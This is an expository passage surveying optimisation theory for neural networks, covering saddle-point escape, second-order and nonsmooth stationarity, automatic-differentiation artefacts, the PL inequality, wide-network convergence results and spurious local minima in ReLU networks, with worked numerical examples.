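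Later methods are faster. Zhou lists accelerated methods that escape saddles with about ε^(−7/4) queries. When the Hessian is Lipschitz, this order is optimal even for just finding a small gradient. *Escape saddle points by a simple gradient-descent based algorithm* (2021) gives a method for noisy gradients that needs about log²(n)/ε⁴ iterations. Close to a saddle, the gradient is nearly the Hessian times the displacement, so the method can find a direction of negative curvature using gradients alone.

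### Stochastic gradients and adaptive methods

SGD is already noisy, which suggests that it should escape saddle points without added noise. Most proofs of this assume that the noise has at least some fixed average strength in every direction. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness*, point out that large networks often violate this assumption. The noise from sampling a data set of N examples lies in a space of at most N − 1 dimensions, and a network can have many more weights than that. For example, ImageNet has about a million training images, while standard vision transformers have more than 10 million weights. The noise can also vanish at a saddle, as it does at the origin in the two-weight network with targets 0.9 and 1.1.

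Qiu and colleagues prove that SGD converges to a strict saddle with probability zero even when the noise is missing in some or all directions. They fix the sequence of random draws, which makes the run a deterministic process with a different update at each step. The saddle need not be a fixed point of these updates, so the usual stable manifold theorem doesn't apply. After a change of variables that absorbs the accumulated randomness in the Hessians, they show that the set of starting points from which SGD converges to the saddle still has zero volume. The same proof covers training that reshuffles the data before each pass.

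In the two-weight network with noisy targets, a step on an example with target y multiplies a + b by 1 + η(y − ab). Near the origin this factor exceeds 1 for both targets, so every step moves the weights away from the saddle unless a + b is exactly zero. SGD avoids the saddle here because of its random start, and the noise does not help.

The theorem requires step sizes that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, and it requires every update to be invertible. Small steps ensure invertibility if the loss on each example is L-smooth with the same L, but the two-weight loss doesn't meet this smoothness condition. The theorem also gives no bound on the escape time.

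For adaptive methods, Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Second-Order Stationary Points*, cite avoidance results for AdaGrad and its variants. One cannot take such results for granted when an optimiser uses only the signs of the gradient, as in the simplified model of Adam. Near the origin of the two-weight network, sign descent without weight decay moves a by η in the direction of b's sign, and b by η in the direction of a's sign. With η = 0.01, the weights (0.004, −0.003) go to (−0.006, 0.007), then back again, and so on forever. If the start is uniformly random in the square from −1 to 1, about one run in 200 ends in such a cycle, so the probability of getting stuck is no longer zero. (Adam's running averages might break the cycle.)

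### Saddles that the Hessian misses

None of these guarantees covers a saddle whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Musat and Boumal give x³ as a counterexample. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent converges to the stationary point at 0 from every start between 0 and 3.33, even though the loss keeps falling as x decreases below 0.

Adding a third layer to the two-weight network creates such a saddle. The loss is then

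f(a,b,c) = ½(abc − 1)²,

with gradient (abc − 1)·(bc, ac, ab). At the origin the gradient is zero, and so is the whole Hessian, because every second derivative still contains at least one of the weights as a factor. The origin therefore satisfies the exact conditions for a second-order stationary point. It isn't a minimum, since f(t,t,t) = ½(1 − t³)² is below ½ for small positive t.

Gradient descent takes much longer to leave this saddle. From (0.001, 0.001, 0.001), with a step size of 0.1, it needs about 10,000 steps to bring the loss below 0.3, compared with about 70 for the two-weight network from (0.001, 0.001). Perturbed gradient descent may well return the origin, since it stops after T steps without a sufficient drop in the loss, and the origin meets its criterion for a correct answer.

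This saddle can be detected using third derivatives, but deeper networks have saddles that require even higher derivatives. With a product of ten weights, all derivatives up to the ninth order vanish at the origin. Checking higher derivatives is also intractable in general. The copositivity example shows this for polynomials of degree four, and Kontogiannis and colleagues cite a proof that finding a fourth-order stationary point is NP-hard.

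### How hard second-order stationary points are to find

Perturbed gradient descent takes a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. An algorithm that is polynomial in the number of digits of ε is harder to obtain, as it is for first-order points. For unconstrained problems, Kontogiannis and colleagues proved in 2024 that finding an approximate second-order stationary point is PLS-complete, so it is exactly as hard as finding a first-order one. They assume a bounded loss whose gradient and Hessian change at limited rates.

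Showing that the problem belongs to PLS requires turning it into a local search over a grid. Moving to the best neighbouring grid point is enough to find first-order points, but the search can get stuck at strict saddles. This happens at the origin of the two-weight network, where changing either weight alone leaves the loss at ½. Kontogiannis and colleagues therefore add moves along directions of negative curvature.

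With constraints, even the definition of a second-order stationary point is less clear. A weaker condition requires nonnegative curvature only along directions that keep every tight constraint tight. A stricter condition requires it along every feasible direction that doesn't raise the loss to first order. In the box 0 ≤ a, b ≤ ½, the origin is a corner, so no direction keeps both constraints tight, and it meets the weaker condition even though it is the worst point in the box. It fails the stricter condition because the loss curves downwards along the feasible direction (1,1). However, checking the stricter condition is coNP-hard when the number of weights can grow.

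In *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization*, Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos (2026) prove that the search under linear constraints is PLS-complete for the weaker definition, and also for the stricter one if the number of weights is fixed and at least two.

| Approximate target | No constraints | Bounded region with linear constraints |
|---|---|---|
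| First-order or KKT point | PLS-complete | CLS-complete |
| Second-order point, weaker definition | PLS-complete | PLS-complete |

On a bounded region, avoiding strict saddles thus makes the problem harder, unless PLS and CLS are equal. The hardness holds on the unit square even if every approximate KKT point is at least 1/12 away from the edge. At that distance, both definitions are equivalent to the unconstrained one, so the boundary doesn't cause the hardness.

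The proof encodes a PLS-complete problem as a network of descending paths inside the square. Joining the paths creates extra stationary points, but each has a direction of clearly negative curvature, so only solutions of the encoded problem are second-order stationary. An algorithm that accepts any KKT point can stop at one of the extra saddles without solving the encoded problem.

### A barrier for continuous update rules

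Projected gradient descent has a continuous update, and all its approximate fixed points are approximate KKT points. The 2026 paper proves that, unless PLS lies within CLS, there is no deterministic, continuous update rule that is computable in polynomial time and whose approximate fixed points are all second-order stationary. Such a rule would reduce finding a second-order stationary point to finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous map, which is a problem in PPAD. All of PLS would then lie in PPAD, and hence in CLS, the overlap of the two classes.

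Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos illustrate the difficulty with the double well (x² − 1)² on the interval from −2 to 2, which is twice the loss of the two-weight network along the line a = b. The function has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. A rule that moves downhill must step left from points just to the left of 0 and right from points just to the right. If the step depends continuously on x, it must be zero at 0, so the maximum is a fixed point even though the second derivative there is −4.

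A continuous rule can avoid this by always moving toward the same minimum. For example, the update x → (x + 1)/2 has 1 as its only fixed point, but it moves a run that starts at the other minimum, −1, uphill to 0. It also requires knowing a minimum in advance, and for a general loss, finding a minimum is the problem we wanted to solve.

With two or more weights, it can be impossible even to choose an escape direction that varies continuously with the weights. For the function x³/6 − xy²/2, the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1 everywhere on the unit circle. An eigenvector for −1, followed continuously once around the circle, returns pointing the opposite way, so any rule that assigns one such direction to each point must jump somewhere. Perturbed gradient descent avoids this problem because its update is random and changes abruptly when the gradient norm crosses the threshold.

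## What does stationarity mean for networks with ReLU kinks?

The convergence theorems for smooth losses assume that the gradient changes gradually. Many networks violate this assumption because they contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute relu(t) = max(0, t). The slope of relu jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0, so the loss can have kinks, where no gradient exists. Stationarity needs a new definition at these points, and the definitions that algorithms can satisfy in a reasonable number of steps guarantee less than a small gradient does for a smooth loss.

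We can put a ReLU between the two weights of the example:

f(a,b) = ½(b·relu(a) − 1)².

For a > 0 this is the old loss. For a < 0 the unit outputs zero and the loss stays at ½, which is one way bad local minima arise. At b = 1, the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (−1, 0) as a crosses zero. No constant L can bound a jump over zero distance, so the descent lemma does not apply. *StoSignSGD* (Yu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also lists max-pooling and mixture-of-experts layers as sources of this problem.

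The function |x| shows how a kink can keep the gradient from shrinking near a minimum. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the minimum, where it is undefined. Gradient descent started at 0.05 with a step size of 0.1 alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. Both points are close to the minimum, but the gradient at each has length 1, so a rule that stops training when the gradient is small would never take effect.

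### The Clarke subdifferential

A function is Lipschitz if its value changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. Such a function has a gradient at almost every point, so we can describe a kink by the gradients around it. The Clarke subdifferential at x consists of all limits of gradients at points converging to x, and all weighted averages of those limits. The point x is Clarke stationary if this set contains zero. Where the gradient is continuous, the set contains only the gradient, so x is Clarke stationary exactly when the gradient is zero.

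As x approaches 0, the derivative of |x| has limits −1 and 1, so the Clarke subdifferential there is the interval [−1, 1], which contains zero. The function −|x| has the same subdifferential at 0, so its sharp maximum is also Clarke stationary. Smooth maxima are stationary too, but near them the loss falls only to second order, whereas −|x| falls at a rate of 1 in either direction from 0.

The same thing happens in the ReLU network at (0, 1). The limits of nearby gradients are (0, 0) and (−1, 0), so the point is Clarke stationary. Yet increasing a lowers the loss immediately and leads straight to the global minimum at (1, 1).

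Fréchet stationarity is stricter than Clarke stationarity and requires that no direction lowers the loss to first order. *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (Ye, 2026) illustrates the difference with |t| and −|t|, which are both Clarke stationary at 0, although only |t| is Fréchet stationary there. For a continuous piecewise affine function, meaning one made of flat pieces, the Fréchet stationary points are exactly the local minima. However, a limit of Fréchet stationary points may not be Fréchet stationary. In the ReLU network, every point (a, 1) with a < 0 has zero gradient, but as a rises to 0 these points converge to (0, 1), which is not Fréchet stationary. Limits of Clarke stationary points are always Clarke stationary, which makes Clarke stationarity more suitable for convergence theorems.

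### False stationary points from automatic differentiation

Training software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program. It must assign a derivative to ReLU at the kink, and TensorFlow and PyTorch both use 0, as *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) notes. The computed gradient for the ReLU network at (0, 1) is therefore zero, and gradient descent stays there.

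The convention can also produce a zero where the function has no kink at all. Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, give the example

relu(x) − relu(−x),

which equals x and has slope 1 everywhere. At x = 0, the chain rule gives relu′(0) + relu′(0), which is 0 under the usual convention. The software reports a stationary point that is not stationary in any of the senses above.

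Setting relu′(0) to ½ would fix this program. But relu(relu(x)) − relu(−x) also equals x, and its computed derivative at 0 is s² + s, where s is the value chosen for relu′(0). This equals 1 only if s is about 0.618 or −1.618, so no single value works for both programs. Bolte and Pauwels (2020) explain the underlying problem in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*: automatic differentiation acts on programs rather than functions. Two programs for the same function can therefore have different computed derivatives.

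To remedy this, Kakade and Lee pick a random direction and differentiate the branches that the program would take just after a tiny move in that direction. For relu(x) − relu(−x) at 0, a move to the right gives x − 0 and a move to the left gives 0 − (−x), so the slope is 1 either way. Under a condition on how the program encodes its branches, this method gives a correct Clarke subgradient with probability one and takes at most six times as much computation as evaluating the function.

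### Convergence without a step count

Standard software does not take this precaution, but Bolte and Pauwels (2019) give a theory of what it computes. In *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, they define a conservative field, which assigns to each point x a set D(x) of vectors. If the weights move along any curve x(t), the loss must change at the rate v·x′(t) for every v in D(x(t)), at almost every time t.

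For x written as relu(x) − relu(−x), we can take D to be {1} away from zero and {0, 1} at zero. The value 0 is wrong but harmless, because a curve either passes through zero in an instant, which does not count, or stays there with zero velocity, in which case every v in {0, 1} gives the correct rate of change.

Bolte and Pauwels prove that backpropagation, the form of automatic differentiation used in training, returns elements of a conservative field for practically all network designs. These elements equal the true gradient except on a finite number of lower-dimensional surfaces. Kinks are not always rare inside a network, so this result cannot be derived by assuming that they are. Bolte and Pauwels drew random weights for small ReLU networks and often found a unit evaluating relu at exactly 0. This happens when every unit in one layer outputs zero, so the next layer receives only zeros.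 With two units per layer and no biases, each layer has a one in four chance of outputting only zeros, so in a ten-layer network it happens in about 92% of random draws.

The field is also enough to prove a convergence theorem. If minibatch SGD uses backpropagation, its step sizes shrink suitably and its weights stay bounded, then every limit point of the run is critical for the field, meaning that zero is a weighted average of elements of D at that point. False stationary points are also critical in this sense, but Bolte and Pauwels show that a randomly initialised run avoids them with probability one if the computer's arithmetic is exact.

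Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues had proved a related theorem in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (2018). They assume that the method receives noisy estimates of true Clarke subgradients, and conclude that every limit point is Clarke stationary. The theorem applies to a class of functions that includes the losses of standard deep networks. Neither theorem bounds the number of steps a run needs to get close to its limit points.

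### Why near-stationarity can take exponential time

When a loss has kinks, no algorithm can guarantee a small gradient in finite time. The function |x − c| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum, c, and no algorithm can count on hitting an unknown c exactly. In 2020 Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues showed that stationary points can similarly be confined to arbitrarily small regions, where an algorithm can miss them. Kornowski and Shamir proved that even getting near such a point can take a number of queries exponential in the number of weights, including for randomised algorithms.

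Kornowski, Padmanabhan and Shamir (2024), in *On the Hardness of Meaningful Local Guarantees in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, extended the result to the loss itself. Their hard losses change by at most the distance moved, start at most 2 above the minimum, and have subgradients shorter than 0.01 only at global minima. Yet with d weights, the probability is at least 1 − 2T·e^(−d/36) that each of the first T points an algorithm visits has a point within distance δ where the loss is lower by more than δ/100, for every δ up to 1. For d = 1,000 and T = one billion, the probability that this fails for any visited point is below 0.2%.

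The hard loss looks like a convex bowl, except inside a cone that opens in a random direction. The cone covers the bottom of the bowl, and within it the loss falls to a global minimum. Outside the cone, an algorithm gets information only about the bowl, which draws it towards the bottom but keeps it from reaching the exact point. To enter the cone, it would have to approach from within 60 degrees of the cone's axis, which is unlikely because in high dimension nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to any given axis.

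### Goldstein stationarity

Zhang and colleagues got around these results by averaging gradients over a neighbourhood, an idea Allen Goldstein introduced in 1977. A point x is (δ, ε)-Goldstein stationary if some weighted average of Clarke subgradients, taken at points within distance δ of x, has length at most ε. For |x|, every point within δ of the minimum qualifies, because the slopes 1 and −1 average to zero.

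Their algorithm has two nested loops. Let G bound the length of the gradients. The inner loop keeps a vector g, which starts as the gradient at x, and tries a step of length δ in the direction −g. If the loss falls by at least δ‖g‖/2, the outer loop accepts the step and begins again at the new point. If it doesn't, the slopes along the attempted step must have been too shallow. The gradient u at a random point of that step then satisfies

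u·g < ½‖g‖²

on average, so u points sufficiently differently from g to be useful. The inner loop replaces g with the shortest vector on the segment between g and u. This raises 1/‖g‖² by at least 1/(16G²) whenever u satisfies the inequality. After on the order of G²/ε² replacements, either the algorithm has found an acceptable step or g is shorter than ε, which makes x Goldstein stationary.

On |x| with δ = 0.01, a run at x = 0.003 has g = 1. The trial step goes to −0.007, where the loss is higher. A random point on this step has slope −1 with probability 0.7. As soon as the inner loop draws such a point, g becomes zero and the algorithm stops.

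Each accepted step lowers the loss by at least δε/2, so there can be at most 2Δ/(δε) of them. Multiplying by the cost of the inner loop gives an order of

G²Δ/(δε³)

queries, whatever the number of weights. The random choice of u is essential, because no deterministic algorithm has a bound that is independent of the number of weights. The plain subgradient method has no such bound at all. Tian and So (2025), in *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions*, cite a theorem that for any number of steps T, step size and starting point, there is a piecewise affine loss with only two weights on which none of the first T points is (0.25, 0.12)-Goldstein stationary.

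### Exact gradients do not help

Algorithms with noisy gradients achieve a rate of δ⁻¹ε⁻³, and for six years nobody knew whether exact gradients allowed a better one. The best lower bound for exact gradients was of order ε⁻². In September 2026, Guy Kornowski's *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* settled the question with a lower bound of order δ⁻¹ε⁻³ for exact gradients. For δ = ε = 0.01, that is 100 million queries, ignoring constants, with or without noise. On smooth losses, exact gradients reduce the number to 10,000.

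The proof constructs a hard function with the same nested structure as the double loop. Its coordinates form about 1/(δε) blocks of about 1/ε² coordinates each. Within a block, each query reveals at most one new coordinate, and the next block stays hidden until more than 1/32 of the current block's coordinates are nonzero. Until the last block is revealed, all gradients within δ of the current point share a common direction, so no average of them can have a small norm. The bound covers all algorithms, including randomised ones, that start at zero and move only along coordinates where an earlier gradient was nonzero. The key idea, using a median to reveal coordinates in order, came up in a conversation with ChatGPT 6 Pro.

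### A softer radius for practical optimisers

Optimisers with momentum average gradients from many past iterates, and some of these may lie outside any fixed radius δ. In 2024 Qinzi Zhang and Ashok Cutkosky therefore replaced the radius with a penalty on distance. A point x is (λ, ε)-stationary if there is a random point y, with a subgradient g at y, such that

‖E[g]‖ + λE‖x − y‖² ≤ ε.

Distant gradients may now contribute, but only with small probability. (The original definition also requires y to equal x on average.) If x is Goldstein stationary with radius √(ε/(2λ)) and tolerance ε/2, it is also (λ, ε)-stationary, because the penalty is at most ε/2. Substituting a radius of order √(ε/λ) into δ⁻¹ε⁻³ gives the rate λ^(1/2)ε^(−7/2). Kornowski proves this rate optimal, again even with exact gradients.

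Researchers have used this notion to analyse Adam, schedule-free methods, which average iterates in place of a learning-rate schedule, and spectral optimisers such as Muon. These analyses need a substitute for the descent lemma, and a random step length can provide one. If s has an exponential distribution with mean 1, then for any step d

E[f(x + sd)] − f(x) = E[∇f(x + sd)·d].

The expected change in the loss thus depends only on gradients at points the algorithm visits, with no assumption about curvature. Yu and colleagues scale steps in this way to prove a Goldstein-type guarantee for StoSignSGD, a version of sign descent that adds noise before taking the sign. Their analysis has the algorithm return the average of a randomly chosen block of consecutive iterates, so the guarantee applies to that average, not to the final weights.

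### What a Goldstein point can still be

For an L-smooth loss, a (δ, ε)-Goldstein point has a gradient no longer than ε + Lδ, so little is lost. With kinks, the guarantee can be much weaker. Consider

f(x,y) = (2 + y)|x| − y/2,

a valley with its floor along the line x = 0. At (1, 0) and (−1, 0), up on the two sides, the gradients are (2, ½) and (−2, ½). Just beside the floor at the origin they are (2, −½) and (−2, −½). These four vectors average to zero, so the origin is Goldstein stationary with δ = 1 and ε = 0. But no point within distance 1 has a subgradient shorter than ½, and the loss keeps falling at a rate of ½ along the valley floor.

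The theorem of Kornowski and colleagues also applies to the polynomial-time algorithms that find Goldstein points, so on the hard losses with a hidden cone, these algorithms return points with much lower losses nearby. A Goldstein point can also be a sharp maximum, since 0 is a Clarke stationary point of −|x|.

### Testing a given point

On a smooth loss, one gradient computation shows whether a point is stationary. For piecewise affine functions, Tian and So prove that testing Clarke stationarity is NP-hard, even to within any fixed tolerance below ½, and that testing for a local minimum is coNP-hard. The Clarke result extends to the losses of convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

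Clarke stationarity can be hard to check because many linear pieces can meet at one point, up to 2^k of them if k units are at their kinks. A few pieces whose gradients average to zero are enough to prove stationarity, but finding them may take an exponential search. The chain rule doesn't solve this problem because it can give too large a set of generalized gradients. For |x| − |x|, which is always zero, applying it to each term separately gives [−2, 2] at 0 instead of {0}. The function x + |x| − |x| would then appear stationary at 0, although its slope is 1.

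A test can enumerate the pieces in time s^(O(d)), where d is the number of weights and s is the length of the problem description, so it runs in polynomial time when d is fixed. Ye proves that no deterministic test can make the exponent grow more slowly than d, assuming that finding a clique of k vertices needs an exponent proportional to k. The result also holds for the losses of some shallow ReLU convolutional networks. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies the clique assumption, but refuting that hypothesis does not overturn the assumption, because the fastest known clique algorithms still have exponents proportional to k.

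*Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (Tian and So, 2023) gives a condition that makes Clarke stationarity easier to test in two-layer ReLU networks. For each hidden unit, the training examples that put it exactly at its kink fall into two groups, depending on whether the kink bends the loss upwards or downwards. If the spans of the two groups' inputs share only the zero vector for every unit, the chain rule is exact, and solving a convex optimisation problem efficiently determines whether a point is Clarke stationary.

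Training almost never lands exactly on a kink, so the test first moves the weights slightly to make every nearly zero ReLU input exactly zero. For |x|, this would move 0.05 to 0, revealing a minimum that the gradient at 0.05 doesn't show. If the original weights are within a small enough distance δ of an ε-Clarke-stationary point, and the condition holds both at that point and at the adjusted weights, then the adjusted weights have a subgradient of norm at most ε plus a constant times δ. A similar bound holds for the gradient of a smooth loss.

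## When is a stationary point a global minimum?

Every stationary point of a convex loss is a global minimum. The same is true of some nonconvex losses, including all those that satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, which bounds the excess loss by a multiple of the squared gradient norm. Neural network losses generally violate this inequality somewhere, but very wide networks satisfy it near a random starting point. In linear networks, every local minimum is a global minimum. Small ReLU networks have spurious local minima, which have a higher loss than the global minimum, and gradient descent often ends in one.

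### The PL inequality

Let f* be the lowest value of the loss. The loss satisfies the PL inequality if there is a number μ > 0 such that

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*) for all x.

At an ε-stationary point, the excess loss f(x) − f* is then at most ε²/(2μ). With μ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.00005. If the gradient is zero, the excess loss is also zero.

Gradient descent also converges much faster under the PL inequality. By the descent lemma, a step of size 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), which the PL inequality bounds below by (μ/L)(f(x) − f*). Each step therefore removes at least a fraction μ/L of the excess loss, so at most (1 − μ/L)^k of the initial excess remains after k steps. Boris Polyak proved this in 1963, and the short proof here follows Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*.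 Optimisation researchers call this rate linear convergence, although the excess loss falls exponentially. With L = 10, an initial excess loss of 2 and ε = 0.01, the general theorem guarantees a gradient of norm at most ε within 400,000 steps. If the PL inequality also holds with μ = 1, then 123 steps are enough, and the excess loss is then at most 0.000005.

A very small μ gives a much weaker guarantee. For example, the function x²/2,000,000 satisfies the inequality with μ = 10⁻⁶. At x = 1,000 its slope is just 0.001, but the inequality only guarantees that the excess loss is at most ½, which is exactly the loss there.

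The PL inequality requires neither convexity nor a unique minimum. Karimi and colleagues give the example x² + 3 sin²x, which curves downwards in places but satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32. Every least-squares problem also satisfies it, even if many different weights fit the data equally well. With noisy gradients and a constant step size, the expected excess loss still falls exponentially, but only down to a level proportional to the step size.

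For the two-weight loss f(a,b) = ½(ab − 1)², the squared gradient norm is (ab − 1)²(a² + b²), so

½‖∇f‖² = (a² + b²)·f.

The factor a² + b² plays the role of μ, and it is small only near the saddle at the origin. From (0.01, 0.01), where the factor is 0.0002, a gradient step of size 0.1 lowers the loss by only about 0.004%. Near (1, 1), where the factor is 2, the same step lowers it by about 36%. Once the loss is at most ⅛, the product ab is at least ½, which makes a² + b² at least 1. The run then satisfies the PL inequality with μ = 1 for as long as the loss stays at or below ⅛.

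Karimi and colleagues point out that typical deep networks have suboptimal stationary points, so their losses cannot satisfy the PL inequality everywhere. Positive results for networks have to show either that training stays in a region where the inequality holds or that the suboptimal stationary points are not local minima.

### Linear networks and matrix factorisation

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by a matrix A and then by a matrix B. Its loss depends only on the product BA, so we can write it as ℓ(BA). We assume that ℓ is convex and differentiable, like the squared error. Fitting a given matrix by a product of two factors is the same problem. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, every local minimum is global.

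Let G be the gradient of ℓ at the product BA. The gradient of the loss is GAᵀ with respect to B and BᵀG with respect to A. Suppose both are zero but G is not, so the point is stationary but not a global minimum. Since GAᵀ = 0 and G ≠ 0, the rows of A do not span the input space. The hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, so these rows are linearly dependent, and vᵀA = 0 for some nonzero vector v. Adding t·wvᵀ to B then leaves BA and the loss unchanged for any number t and vector w. But the gradient with respect to A becomes t·v(wᵀG), which is nonzero when t ≠ 0 and w is suitably chosen. When t is small, this new point is close to the original and has the same loss, but a small step from it lowers the loss. The original point is therefore not a local minimum.

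In the two-weight network, moving from the origin to (0, t) leaves ab at zero and the loss at ½. The partial derivative with respect to a is then −t, so when t is positive, the loss falls as a increases.

Similar results hold for deeper linear networks, and *A Critical View of Global Optimality in Deep Learning* (Yun et al., 2018) derives many of them from one theorem about differentiable losses. The argument above does not cover narrow hidden layers combined with missing data, as in matrix completion, which aims to recover a low-rank matrix from some of its entries. Other work has shown that matrix completion also has no spurious local minima under suitable assumptions.

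The absence of spurious minima does not guarantee that training succeeds. The run must also converge and avoid the saddles, some of which may not be strict, like the one in the three-weight network. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work proved a strong result for linear networks under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Under conditions on the layer sizes, gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every start. For SGD, the paper proves only convergence to the set of stationary points, and only with a penalty on large weights. The penalty keeps the weights bounded, and nobody has yet proved that they stay bounded under the plain squared loss.

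### Very wide networks near their starting point

For nonlinear networks, we can look for the PL inequality in the derivatives of the outputs. Let r be the vector of errors on all training examples, with f = ½‖r‖², and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. It has one row for each output on each example. The chain rule gives ∇f = Jᵀr, so

½‖∇f‖² = ½ rᵀJJᵀr ≥ λf,

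where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ. This matrix is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In the two-weight network J is (b, a), so the kernel is the number a² + b². If λ is positive, the gradient can be zero only when the network fits every example. This requires at least as many weights as there are rows in J.

In a very wide network, λ can stay almost constant throughout training. To see this, we can widen the two-weight network to m pairs of weights, with the output

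(a₁b₁ + … + aₘbₘ)/√m,

and draw every weight from a standard normal distribution. The kernel is the average of aᵢ² + bᵢ² over the pairs, which is close to 2 for large m. Suppose the initial error is 1. If the kernel stays near 2, gradient flow removes the error after moving the weights a total distance of only about 0.71. With m = 10,000, the weight vector has a length of about 141, so this movement barely changes it or the kernel. The saddle at the origin still exists, but it is about 141 away from the start.

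*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, for nonlinear networks, the derivatives at the start can be rich enough to fit the labels with little change to the network's features. A proof has to show that λ is not too small at the start and that it changes little during training, and both usually require a large width. *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (Jakhmola, 2025) lists the widths used in earlier proofs for n training examples. They range from order n for some smooth activations to n⁶ for a two-layer ReLU network and n¹⁴ for deep ReLU networks. With 1,000 examples, n¹⁴ is 10⁴². These widths are sufficient, but real networks may need far less.

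The proof works because the weights hardly move, but this also limits what it explains. Such a network behaves like a linear model around its starting point and learns few new features. Training it also often requires a step size inversely proportional to the width.

### Theorems for general architectures

Two recent papers try to do without extreme width and cover many architectures at once. Jakhmola considers gradient flow on the squared loss for networks with at least as many weights as examples times outputs. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue that the kernel has at any time up to T. The theorem states that the loss at any time t ≤ T is at most

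e^(−2λ₀t) times the initial loss,

and that λ₀ is positive with probability one. The main idea is that the kernel is singular only where certain determinants are zero, and these points form a set of zero volume.

Jakhmola concludes that gradient flow almost surely converges to a global minimum, but this does not follow, because λ₀ can shrink as T grows. Consider a network with one weight w, the activation z³ − 3z and a single training example with input 1 and target 10. It has enough weights for the theorem, and its loss is

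½(w³ − 3w − 10)².

The output has a local maximum of 2 at w = −1. From every start below w = 1, gradient flow converges to w = −1, where the loss is 32, although a weight near 2.61 fits the example perfectly. The kernel, (3w² − 3)², can be positive throughout such a run, but it goes to zero so quickly that the bound on the loss never falls below 32.

The extension to ReLU networks fails even when the network has more weights than training examples. In the two-weight ReLU network with one example, *a* starts negative in half of all random initializations with symmetric signs, and the loss then stays at ½.

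Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, makes a more cautious claim about networks with smooth components, including a common type of transformer. One theorem shows that gradient descent reaches a neighbourhood of a stationary point from almost every starting point, under conditions on the step size and the local shape of the loss. Another shows that every stationary point outside a set of zero volume fits all the training data.

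The second theorem also relies on the matrix J. For smooth networks of this kind, J has full row rank except on a set of zero volume, provided that one suitable layer is wide enough. In Wang's example, that layer's width must exceed the number of training examples times the output dimension. This is far below most NTK requirements, and the other layers can be narrow. For a million images and 1,000 classes, the layer would still need more than a billion units.

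Wang warns that training may approach stationary points in the excluded set from outside. This is a serious limitation. Where J has full row rank, a zero gradient implies a perfect fit, so any spurious local minimum must lie in the excluded set. In the one-weight example, J is zero only at w = −1 and w = 1. These two points have zero total length, yet training converges to one of them from every start below 1. If the excluded set contains only strict saddles, as in the two-weight network, training from a random start almost surely does not converge to it, but there is no comparable guarantee for local minima.

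We can close this gap by assuming a strong enough condition at every setting of the weights instead of almost every one. *Grassmannian Geometry and Global Convergence of Variable Projection for Neural Networks* does this for a method that solves for the output weights exactly and trains only the remaining ones. The January 2026 paper assumes that small changes to the remaining weights can tilt the space of functions spanned by the features in every direction that matters. Every stationary point of the reduced loss is then either a perfect fit or a global maximum, where the features don't help predict the targets. This leaves no exceptional set, but the assumption is much stronger than Wang's.

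### How ReLU networks get stuck

In the simplest bad local minima, every hidden unit is inactive, meaning that it outputs zero on every training example. This happens in the two-weight ReLU network when a < 0. Adding hidden units makes training less likely to start in such a flat region but cannot remove it. For example, with a single positive input and random weight signs, ten hidden units all start inactive with probability 1/1,024.

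Bad local minima can also occur when every unit is active. Suppose there are three training examples, with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 1, 0 and 1. Two ReLUs can fit them exactly, because |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). Suppose instead that the biases keep all hidden units active on all three inputs, and that the network outputs the constant ⅔. The units stay active after any small change to the parameters, so the output on these inputs remains a linear function of x. No linear function fits the targets better than the constant ⅔, whose total loss is ⅓. The point is therefore a local minimum, and there are infinitely many others like it. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, a later version of the paper by Yun et al., proves that infinitely many spurious local minima exist for almost all practical datasets when the activation is ReLU or similar.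 It concludes that having no spurious local minima is in general a special property of linear networks.

Such constructions do not show how often training ends in a bad minimum. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured this in a setting that seems favourable to training. A fixed network of k ReLUs with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 generates the targets, and a second network of the same form with n units is trained to match them. The loss is the expected squared error over normally distributed inputs, so a shortage of data plays no role. A perfect solution exists whenever n ≥ k.

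The experiment ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each pair of sizes up to 20. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended at a verified spurious local minimum.

| Units in the target network (k) | Same number of units (n = k) | One extra unit (n = k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 7 | 5.5% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 21.8% | none found |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
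| 11 | 45.5% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
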